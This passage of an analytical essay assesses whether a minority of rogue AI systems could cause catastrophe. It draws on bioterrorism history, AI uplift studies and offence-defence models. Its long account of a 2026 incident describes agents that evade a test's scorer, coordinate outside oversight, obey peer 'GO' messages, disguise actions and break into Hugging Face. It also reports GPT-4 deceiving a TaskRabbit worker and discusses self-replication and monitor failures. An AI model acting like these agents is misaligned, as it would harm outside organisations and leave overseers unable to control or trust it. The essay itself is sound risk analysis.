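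A few extreme events thus dominate the harm from terrorism, as the argument about outliers requires. Clauset and colleagues add that the largest attacks need no special explanation, since they lie on the same curve as the small ones. But the curve also gives sceptics a good argument. Extended to a million deaths, it implies that about one in eight million attacks above the cut-off would be that deadly. The database has about 14 attacks above the cut-off a year, so one that deadly would be expected roughly once every half a million years. The extrapolation is crude, but anyone who uses the record of terrorism to argue that civilisation could end must assume that technology will change the curve.

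Up to 2006 there was little sign of such a change. The most severe attacks were about as frequent as they had been thirty years earlier, although smaller ones had become more common. That supports Hanson's view, at least for the period before modern AI.

The type of weapon may matter. Chemical and biological attacks had the lowest exponent of any category, about 1.5, which would mean a much heavier tail. But there were only 19 such attacks, and the researchers note that the recorded casualties for the largest, the Tokyo subway attack, are too high. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) puts the injured at more than 5,500.

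Researchers do not agree on why the power law appears. Clauset and colleagues suggest that states and terrorists compete over which plots go ahead, and that large plots are much less likely to survive. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) models terrorist cells that merge and break apart until their sizes follow a power law, and assumes that the severity of attacks increases with the size of the cell. If that assumption is right, a lone attacker normally causes relatively little harm, but a tool that did the work of other cell members could let one person cause far more.

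### A rich cult and an expert insider

Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme is evidence against the idea that a small group can use weapons of mass destruction, although the cult's better-known Tokyo attack is often cited as proof of it. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed senior members of the cult, some of them on death row, for the report *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011). Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on that report and describes what may be the largest non-governmental biological weapons programme.

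By 1995, the cult had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Between 1990 and 1993, members repeatedly released what they believed to be botulinum toxin or anthrax around Tokyo, near targets that included the parliament and an airport. They are not known to have harmed anyone. One member fell into a production tank and nearly drowned, but did not appear to fall ill afterwards. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, came to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

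Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous microbe. Even with one, several later obstacles would probably have stopped it. He emphasises tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily write down. The programme's head knew viruses but had little practice with bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said, as quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Danzig considered chemical weapons more accessible to people with the right training, and the cult eventually killed people with one.

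Bleek warns against taking too much comfort from this. The cult failed partly because it was careless and impatient, and a later group might be more careful and patient. The cult also kept trying, and it moved from murdering individuals to attacking crowds without much hesitation.

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to two US senators and several news organisations. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. According to the Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), they also contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms, about 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and one large sorting centre in Washington stayed shut for more than two years.

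Investigators spent seven years on the case and considered more than 1,000 possible suspects. Genetic tests led the FBI to a single batch of spores, which Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, had created and maintained. Few people had had access to the batch, and an earlier suspect from the same institute was not one of them. Investigators then asked which of those with access also had the skill to make the powder. They concluded that Ivins had acted alone.

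Ivins died in July 2008, before prosecutors could seek an indictment, so no court tested the case. A scientific committee later reviewed the laboratory evidence and found that this evidence alone could not establish the origin of the anthrax, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). The committee called the scientific evidence consistent with the FBI's conclusions but "not as definitive as stated", the Associated Press (2011) reported.

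If the FBI was right, one insider without a budget or followers managed to kill people with anthrax, which a rich cult had failed to do despite years of effort. The letters killed five people, although the sender, unlike the cult, was probably not trying to kill as many as possible, since two of the letters advised the reader to take penicillin. The sender's advantage was skill and access to the material. An AI system can offer advice on technique but cannot supply the spores. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so each additional victim had to come into contact with the powder, whereas a contagious pathogen could spread beyond the people first exposed.

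### A trial of AI in the laboratory

If hands-on skill was Aum's problem, the obvious thing to test is whether AI can teach it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such experiment, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Without instruction from staff, the participants worked on five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence.

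The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also usually got further through each task, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

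Several findings may explain why the models helped so little. The models often gave wrong answers about which genetic sequences and materials to use, and novices could not spot the errors. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show the hand movements involved.

The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to finish the core tasks. So few people in either group did that, if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. They would have been much more likely to detect an effect large enough to turn most novices into competent virologists. The trial found nothing close to the hundredfold increase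 in capable people that the previous section supposed for illustration. It also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

However, the models dated from mid-2025, and the participants had only four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that several leading AI companies have since restricted their systems because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop chemical or biological weapons. This is weaker than evidence that the models do help, but it means that the companies' own tests no longer reassure them.

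### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

The evidence of what AI adds is much more direct for hacking, which needs no laboratory. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was doing defensive tests for a security company. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions in each operation. The group got into a small number of its targets.

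If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff can in principle run five to ten times as many operations. This does not show that a novice could have done the same, because the group was professional and presumably chose its targets and tools with care. Claude also made mistakes that someone had to catch, such as reporting that it had obtained passwords that did not work. The percentages come from Anthropic, and no outsider has the records needed to check them.

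AI systems have become more capable since then. Herzog and colleagues describe how Anthropic restricted public access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. That summer, AI agents broke into Hugging Face and other organisations during tests, which shows that such systems can get into real networks that nobody had told them to target. The break-ins were serious but nowhere near devastating, and they don't show how much harm a system could do if it tried to cause as much as possible.

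### Whether practical bottlenecks will hold

Novices with an AI adviser still failed in the laboratory, which fits the argument of Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who treat AI as a normal technology. They distinguish what a system is capable of from its power to change the world around it. A new capability has large effects only after passing through people, organisations and physical processes, which move slowly. They therefore place the main defences against misuse outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will be used for marketing or fraud, but a spam filter can still catch it. Similarly, someone with a perfect plan for a biological weapon would still need materials, equipment, practical skill and a way to avoid detection.

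The counterargument is that these bottlenecks have held because expertise was scarce, and AI makes it plentiful. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that one motivated person with AI might be able to do what once took teams of experts and significant resources. The espionage campaign is the best evidence for this so far, while the wet-lab trial most strongly suggests otherwise.

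Both sides can be partly right, because an attack succeeds only if every step does. Suppose a plan has five steps and an attacker has a 20% chance at each. The chance of completing all five is 0.2^5, or about one in 3,000. If AI raises the chance to 80% at two of the steps, the attacker becomes 16 times as likely to succeed, yet still fails more than 99% of the time. If AI raises it to 80% at all five, the attacker succeeds about a third of the time. The figures are invented, and real steps are not independent, but they show why help with some steps can greatly increase the risk in relative terms and still leave a catastrophe unlikely.

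Nearly every step in hacking takes place on a computer, so AI can help with all of them. In biology, it can help most with planning and troubleshooting, less with the handwork, and hardly at all with getting restricted material. An AI system acting without a human partner would also have to trick, hire or persuade someone to do the physical work. Of these obstacles, the handwork is the most likely to disappear, because laboratories can automate it. Hong and colleagues specifically say that their results may not apply to AI connected to automated laboratory equipment.

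## How one rogue instance gains numbers

An AI system that cannot do laboratory work, or that needs more computers than it has, must get help, and the argument's third premise is that it can. It might copy itself, pay or deceive people, or influence other AI systems that are already running. The evidence is strongest for influence over other AI systems, and most of it comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety group, published a joint investigation of the attack.

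### Copying itself

To copy itself without permission, an AI system would have to get hold of its own weights, pay for or take over computers powerful enough to run them, and then keep the copy running. Failure at any stage would leave it without a working copy. The UK's AISI tests models on skills that these steps require, and success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI cautions that success in controlled tests does not show that a model could copy itself under real conditions. Companies guard their weights, and cloud providers check who is paying.

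Even a system with all the skills would spread only if its copies multiplied faster than people shut them down. Suppose each copy makes an average of R further copies before someone removes it. If R is 0.8, one original leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 systems in total, including itself, before the copying stops. If R is 2, the twentieth generation has about a million members. A gradual improvement in skill could therefore make little difference until R passes 1, and a very large difference after that. AISI's scores can't be converted into a value of R, because R depends on the defenders as well as the model.

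A rogue instance inside an AI company may not need to copy itself. OpenAI itself started tens of thousands of agents in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Later in the incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents turned back to the company's own networks between 13 and 19 July and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. A system would need control of computers like these to start copies nobody had asked for.

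### Paying or deceiving people

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, outside testers had the model message a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, for help with a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher operated the website for the model, so the episode is better evidence of its willingness to deceive than of its ability to recruit people by itself. The AISI test agent had no such help when it invented identities to pressure a software maintainer, but the maintainer turned it down.

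The agents that attacked Hugging Face were inconsistent about deceiving people. One of them had found a way to send email and considered asking the owner of a private dataset for access. It asked the other agents to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get around security), and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that objected had itself found the login credentials used against Hugging Face and made the first break-in. Redwood Research also describes an agent that submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a bland description that made it look harmless.

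Each of these deceptions was small and brief. A system that depended on people to run a laboratory or maintain its computers would need them to cooperate for months, possibly after they began to suspect what they were working for.

### Spreading instructions between AI systems

Well before the July attack, researchers had shown that harmful instructions could spread between AI agents. In *Agent Smith* (2024), Xiangming Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that chatted in pairs and could exchange images. They planted one specially altered image in a single agent's memory. The image made an agent produce harmful output and pass the image on, and it eventually reached almost every agent. If every affected agent passes such an image to one new agent per round, the number of affected agents doubles each round, and a single agent can reach a million others in about 20 rounds.

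The simulation depended on a human attacker to design the image and on agents similar enough for the same image to work on nearly all of them. A newer paper, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), argues that individually well-aligned systems can still form a harmful group when they cooperate. It cites a finding by Shen and colleagues that organisations of several agents can achieve their goals more effectively while becoming less aligned. The Hugging Face attack is weak evidence for Großmann's claim, because many of the agents were trying to cheat before they met any others, but it does show influence spreading through ordinary messages without a human attacker.

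### The attack on Hugging Face

From 7 July, OpenAI ran its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 capture-the-flag hacking tasks. In each task, an agent had to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a flag. The set included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, at least some of which were impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they discussed some of the tasks with one another. According to OpenAI's technical report, the 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks they discussed. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

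Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could find it, and this became the main message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting these flags. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

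About ten hours after the board opened, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder gave it a file of notes, and the new agent began to organise the others. METR estimates that it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, though its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July. Agents that took on its assignments often delegated parts of them. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that originated with the new agent. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

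Some of the work required agents to risk their own tasks. The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to do experiments that might end their runs. One recruit tried to delay its experiment, writing that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget. Another agent told it to honour its commitment because the result would "save hundreds", and the recruit appears to have gone ahead.

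The attack grew out of the effort to fool the scorer. The founder had noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had login credentials. On 10 July, another agent found working ones on the public internet and shared them. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to release private data. A second agent repeated this and posted the method on the board. Hundreds of others then stopped what they were doing and joined in. That afternoon, a third agent gained deeper access and became one of the main organisers of the attack. By then, about 60% of the traffic on the board concerned Hugging Face.

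| Group | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| Launched in the tests | Tens of thousands |
| Used the main message board from 8 to 13 July | About 1,200 |
| Took part in the attack | About 700 |
| Had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began | 533 |
| Joined the attack, out of those 533 | Over 90% |

Agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including every central organiser of the attack that the investigators had identified. The investigators do not know why, but think an outside process probably ended the runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

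Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts seldom changed what they did. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as authorisation and continued. A few agents refused to take part. The investigators searched the transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human or reporting the activity outside the group, but none that tried.

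### How much the investigators could see

The investigators had six days at OpenAI over three visits to answer seven agreed questions. They looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the earlier message boards and the later break-in at OpenAI. Their scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so.

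The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and estimate that these cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. About 7% of the transcripts contain at least one step where an agent disguised what it was doing. The cases they found were small, obvious tests, but a skilful disguise would have been harder to find.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so AI agents did much of the analysis. These agents were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, which accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. Redwood Research reports that these analysts made errors, often sided with the agent they were reading about, and could have been deceptive without anyone noticing. The investigators had no access to the unreleased model behind the other 95%, so they could not rerun any part of the incident to see what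 would have happened without a given message.

The approximate number of agents on the board is fairly certain, because the messages themselves survive. The agents' motives are much less certain, because an AI system classified them and nobody checked its classifications closely.

### A trigger and a common disposition

A few agents founded the board, organised its work and made the first break-ins. They may have led well-behaved agents to misbehave, or they may have given a large group an opportunity that most of its members were already inclined to take. The evidence mostly supports the second explanation.

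If the founder had not started its message board, another agent would probably have started a similar one before long. Other agents had started a separate board about five hours earlier, without the founder's knowledge. Agents had also been leaving one another messages during training since May, and OpenAI had unknowingly wiped an earlier board when it rebuilt some of its systems on 6 July.

The coordinator wasn't essential to the attack either. It sent some assignments related to Hugging Face, but other agents were the main organisers, and the board was busiest on 11 July, after the coordinator's share of the assignments had fallen. The investigators had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour for recruitment. Of these, 97 cited getting information about the scorer or access to it, but only 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour,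 and 21 cited helping other agents. An agent could give several reasons, and the classifications are rough, but most of these agents apparently saw the attack as useful for their own purposes.

If a triggering message reaches N agents and each has a probability q of joining, the expected number of recruits is N × q. For the 533 agents already on the board, that is about 480 recruits if q is 0.9 and about five if q is 0.01. Removing one rogue agent helps only if no other agent would have done the same thing. If each of the 533 agents had an independent 1% chance of making the first break-in, the chance that at least one would do so was over 99%.

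The disposition may have come from training. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and believes some of them generalised from this to using channels of their own. In rare cases during training, agents used improvised channels even though the tool was switched off, and training then reinforced the behaviour. In one training run for the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly steady, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

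The 90% figure is weak evidence about AI agents as a whole. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most 6% of the agents launched ever used the board. Those that did were mostly stuck on tasks that no model had solved, and agents with larger computing budgets were more likely to find it. OpenAI describes the incident as misaligned behaviour in an "outlier scenario", which combined impossible tasks, very long runs and messages that drew agents away from their goals. It also found that the model's tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym can fall more than 100-fold when it runs with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions.

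The disposition to attack was common among the agents on the board on 11 July, and the few that refused were the outliers. OpenAI may be right that the scenario was unusual, and the disposition may be rare among the same models in commercial use, where far more instances run.

A sceptic could also say that the messages created the disposition rather than just revealing it. OpenAI says that one cause of the incident was agents adopting goals from one another, and the agent that obeyed the "GO" message had been about to hold back. Testing fresh copies of the model in the same situation, with and without the messages, could help settle this, but the investigators had no access to the model. Even if the sceptic is right, the agents shared a disposition to accept another agent's word as permission. OpenAI now plans to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

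### What a majority can tolerate

Engineers have long built systems that keep working when some of their parts fail or lie. The standard result comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), by the computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease. They imagined generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. A "Byzantine" fault is one in which a unit may do anything, including telling different lies to different units. To tolerate f such faults, a group needs at least

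n = 3f + 1

units. One way to see why is to count the answers that a group of n units can rely on when it takes a vote:

1. The f faulty units may never answer, so the group has to be able to decide after hearing from n − f units.
2. The missing answers may instead belong to honest units that are slow, in which case all f faulty units are among those that answered.
3. That leaves n − 2f honest answers, which must outnumber the f faulty ones. So n − 2f must be greater than f, and n must be at least 3f + 1.

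A group of four can therefore tolerate one faulty unit, and a group of 1,200 can tolerate 399. If a trusted official collects every vote and no unit can stay silent or forge another's vote, only a majority of the units must work correctly, so 1,200 units can tolerate 599 faulty ones.

OpenAI did not rely on a vote among its agents, but the bound can be used to check whether one would have worked. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board took part in the attack, more than even the looser limit of 599. For the 533 agents that were there beforehand, the stricter limit is 177. Before the method for getting data out of Hugging Face reached the board, about 20% of the agents were taking part. If that share applies to the 533, 107 of them were taking part, and a vote would still have worked. Within hours, the number had passed 480, well over the limit.

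The bound is still valid, but it applies only if no more than f units are faulty at once. Designers often justify that assumption by expecting units to fail independently. If each of 1,200 units had an independent 10% chance of being faulty, about 120 would be faulty on average, and there would almost never be 400. A shared disposition can break the assumption without first raising the count of faulty units, because a unit that would join an attack looks the same as an honest one until something triggers it. Someone counting the agents attacking Hugging Face on 9 July would have found almost none, though most of those that later had the chance to attack did so.

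## Whether well-behaved AI systems can stop the few

A vote among AI agents can overrule a few faulty ones, but not hundreds that are all disposed to join an attack. Defenders can also watch networks, repair software, stock medicines and switch machines off, and they may have far more AI systems working for them than a rogue has. The argument's fourth premise is that these defences will fail or come too late. Many sceptics who would accept the other three premises reject this one.

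### Strength in numbers

LeCun trusts good AI systems to defeat the bad ones. In 2023, a reader of a Center for AI Safety newsletter made a related objection to Bengio's argument. A superhuman rogue AI might be catastrophic for people today, the reader wrote, but by the time one exists, people will have superhuman or nearly superhuman AI of their own. The reader had met this objection more often than any other among sceptics who think superhuman AI is possible.

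Another reader gave two replies. The first was that AI that improves AI might advance so fast that the rogue system would face defenses hardly better than those of 2023. The second was that a defensive AI has to be safe as well as powerful, so there is little reason to expect it to be ready first. The first reply depends on one system making a sudden leap in ability, but the second applies even if progress is gradual and rival companies keep pace with one another.

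Bengio argues that good AI systems will not necessarily win just because most of their owners are good people. An owner's goodwill does not guarantee that the AI will behave well, and a rogue minority could choose a form of attack that strongly favors the attacker.

### Copying what the rogue does

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano stated the optimistic case more precisely. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would give them a similar amount of "flexible influence". Flexible influence means resources, such as money and computers, that can serve whatever goals the holder later chooses. If a rogue AI gets rich by trading shares, for example, well-behaved AI systems can trade shares for their owners too. If people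 and their aligned AI systems start with 99% of the world's resources, they should therefore end up with about 99% of the influence.

Christiano assumed this for the sake of argument, and he discusses ways it could be false. For example, a rogue that cares only about the distant future could be more patient than people, investing everything it has while they also want to live well now. He thinks this might give the rogue a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics.

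Whether the advantage really is a one-time gain matters a great deal. Suppose a rogue AI starts with 1% of all resources. If it multiplies them by ten once while everyone else's stay the same, its share rises to about 9% and stops there. If its resources instead grow by 20% a year while everyone else's grow by 10%, it will own half the total after about 53 years.

Christiano also worries that people will hand resources to an unaligned AI because doing so seems wise at the time. Even if researchers learn how to align AI systems, some owners may not bother to align theirs.

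Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, replied that copying a rogue's strategies conflicts with another safety goal, corrigibility. A corrigible AI lets its users correct it and respects what they currently want. Users make mistakes, so an AI that defers to them will plan worse than a rogue that doesn't. A corrigible AI also can't copy a strategy that is too subtle for its users to understand.

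Christiano answered that he had broad wishes in mind, such as making money and keeping the user in control of the profits, rather than specific ones such as starting a car company. Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier examples were much narrower, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected Christiano of using narrow wishes to argue that the AI would be safe and broad ones to argue that it could compete. Christiano said the narrow systems are only a stage in training, and the AI that people use would draw on a smarter AI's judgement about which resources are worth having. The main question is whether an AI can carry out plans that its users do not fully understand and still leave them in control.

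Even if Christiano is right, his assumption is about influence, and some outliers do not want influence. Well-behaved systems can match a rogue that builds factories by building their own, but they cannot protect people from a pathogen by releasing another one. Strategy-stealing is therefore a good reply to the fear that a rogue will gradually outgrow everyone else, but a poor reply to the fear that it will destroy things.

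### Why a stronger defender could still lose

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Steven Byrnes (2022) argues the opposite, that powerful, good AGIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. One reason is that Byrnes expects the offence-defence balance to favour attackers in important cases, meaning that they would have the advantage over defenders for equal effort. He also argues that defenders would be short of resources and that people would not trust good AGIs enough to let them act.

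The last reason is easy to underrate. A defensive AI might need permission to rewrite a power company's software overnight or cut a hospital off from the internet. The people in charge would have good reason to hesitate, because a system powerful enough to stop a rogue AI could do great harm if it malfunctioned. The Hugging Face attack would not reassure them, since investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human, although nobody had assigned those agents to guard anything.

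The law also restrains defenders more than attackers. A security company can protect its clients' computers, but it usually can't break into a stranger's server to shut down a rogue AI running on it. The police may have that power, but only within their own country. If the owner of a dangerous system insists that it is harmless, perhaps nobody can lawfully stop it until it commits a crime. Meanwhile, a rogue AI can steal computing power and pay helpers with stolen money.

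Acting legally also has advantages, since defenders can work openly with governments, banks and internet companies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes experimental malware that, while running, uses an outside AI service to write code that evades antivirus software. The provider can disable such malware by suspending the attacker's account. Putting the AI model inside the malware would avoid this weakness, but models were too large for that when the report was written.

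Good AI systems can also be targets. Bengio and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises an AI system used for defence could leave the whole organisation exposed. The attacker might hide instructions in text that the system reads, or tamper with the model during development so that it covertly follows somebody else's aims. Tampering worries some researchers because it could give a small group influence over every copy of a model, including those used for defence. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden aims, but nobody has established that an attacker could do this in practice, and some experts expect ordinary security to prevent it.

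Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The remedies he considers feasible are extreme:

- forcibly preventing anyone from building an AGI
- relying on friendly AGIs that are not corrigible
- building a massive defence against all AGIs after one of them has caused a catastrophe

He thinks people are unlikely to adopt any of them. The second would resolve Dai's conflict by giving up corrigibility, so nobody could correct the defender if its makers had misjudged it.

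### One undefended route

According to the single-domain argument, a rogue AI that can win in one domain, such as hacking or biology, defeats the entire defence if winning there is enough for its purpose. Suppose a rogue has three routes to catastrophe, with success chances of 1%, 1% and 40%. If the routes are independent, the chance that all three defences hold is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.6, or about 59%. Perfecting the first two defences would raise this only to 60%.

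The logic is sound, but it depends heavily on the words "enough for its purpose". Emptying one bank's accounts would be a serious crime but would not end civilisation. Few routes to that outcome are plausible. Seth Herd, in a comment on the LessWrong essay *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, calls nuclear weapons the biggest risk. An engineered pandemic is another candidate. If the list is short, defenders can concentrate on it. They would still be exposed to any route they had not thought of, and a very capable rogue might be better than they are at finding one.

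### Many openings, many steps

Either attackers or defenders can have the advantage, depending on how many times each has to succeed. Suppose a group of hospitals has 50 servers that anyone on the internet can reach, and each has a 99% chance of withstanding an attack. If the servers fail independently, the chance that all 50 hold is 0.99^50, or about 60%, so an attacker who tries every server has about a 40% chance of getting in. If each server instead has a 99.9% chance of withstanding an attack, the chance that all 50 hold rises to about 95%.

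Now suppose that an attack takes ten steps, each with a 90% chance of going unnoticed, and that the defender can stop it by noticing any one of them. The attacker completes all ten unnoticed with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%.

Many attacks combine the two. If an intruder must first find an open server and then complete ten steps unnoticed, the chance of success is about 14%. With ten attempts, each with that same chance, the chance of succeeding at least once is 77%. Much therefore depends on whether the intruder can try again after failing. A burglar who gets caught goes to prison, but a rogue AI that loses one instance may be able to start another.

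Defenders also have to notice an attack in time. OpenAI learned what its agents had done to Hugging Face only after the attack was over.

Several layers of defence help if they fail for different reasons. If three monitors each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all of them. But if the monitors are copies of one AI model and miss the same attacks, one in ten gets through, and adding more copies doesn't reduce that share.

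### What more investment does

Attackers and defenders will probably both spend much more on AI, so it matters which side gains when both do. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that in simple models of invasions and cyberattacks, extra investment by both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender.

Earlier writers often described the offence-defence balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is 3:1, which implies that $6 million would beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe drop this assumption. They write the attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D. The balance at a given D is then

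D ÷ (the smallest A that achieves a chosen level of success).

A larger value means an easier attack, and the value can change as D grows.

For example, if a wall covers half of a border, an invader can go around it. Doubling its length closes the gap and makes the wall far more than twice as useful. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite France's Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications that did not extend along the Belgian border, in part because of the cost. Germany's successful plan in 1940 took advantage of this gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have fared notably better if both sides had spent twice as much.

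A simplified calculation produces the same pattern for software. Suppose a program has ten unknown flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them separately, and each side finds any given flaw with probability p. The defender repairs every flaw it finds before the attacker can use it. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it, which has probability p(1 − p). The chance that the attacker ends up with at least one usable flaw is

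1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

When both sides are bad at finding flaws, the attacker usually has none to exploit. When both are moderately good, the attacker has plenty, because each side finds flaws that the other misses. When both are very good, the defender has repaired nearly all of the flaws.

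Defenders gain the advantage in the second half of the pattern only if they keep up with attackers. If the attacker finds 90% of the flaws and the defender finds 10%, the attacker will almost certainly have one to use. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this point about organisations that are slow to modernise. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is useful in practice only if companies invest in defence, since an attacker who invests something will have an advantage over a defender who invests nothing. New code also brings new flaws, so a defender who has found 99% of them may not stay at that level.

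Other kinds of conflict need not follow the pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe think its conditions may hold for defence against drone swarms but probably not for missile defence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is useful to ask which side the balance favours. The term can refer to the cost of an attack, the damage it does or several other things, and the goal is to shift the balance towards defence whatever the answer.

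### Software

Well-behaved AI systems have the best chance of stopping rogue ones when the target is software, because defenders can repair it. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, teams used AI systems to search real software for flaws. Bengio and colleagues report that one system, working without human help, found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted, as well as some that nobody had planted. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for software flaws, helped identify a critical one in a widely used database engine.

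If both sides found 77% of the flaws in the ten-flaw calculation, the attacker would still have a usable one 86% of the time. The attacker's chance is past its peak by then, so further progress on both sides would help the defender, but 86% is still far from safe. The calculation may overstate the danger because it assumes that the two sides search independently. An attacker and a defender with the same AI model would tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who searched first would leave few behind. Shared blind spots are dangerous among guards, but here they would also limit the attacker, who would miss the same flaws as the defender.

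The evidence that AI can repair flaws is weaker than the evidence that it can find them. AI companies have announced agents meant to find and fix flaws, and researchers have suggested having AI rewrite large bodies of code to make them more secure, but announcements and proposals show less than a competition with planted flaws. Users still have to install each repair, and industry analysts quoted by Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers now exploit flaws so quickly that users have less and less time to do this. A hospital also has to be sure that an automated repair won't break its equipment. There is no standard way to check the quality of AI tools, which makes it hard for critical services to adopt them, while attackers can use them without that assurance.

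Defenders can also have trouble getting access to AI tools. A request to find a flaw looks much the same whether the person asking wants to fix it or exploit it, so a model that refuses all such requests also refuses defenders. Some developers instead offer certain products only to vetted organisations, which can give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have the same tools.

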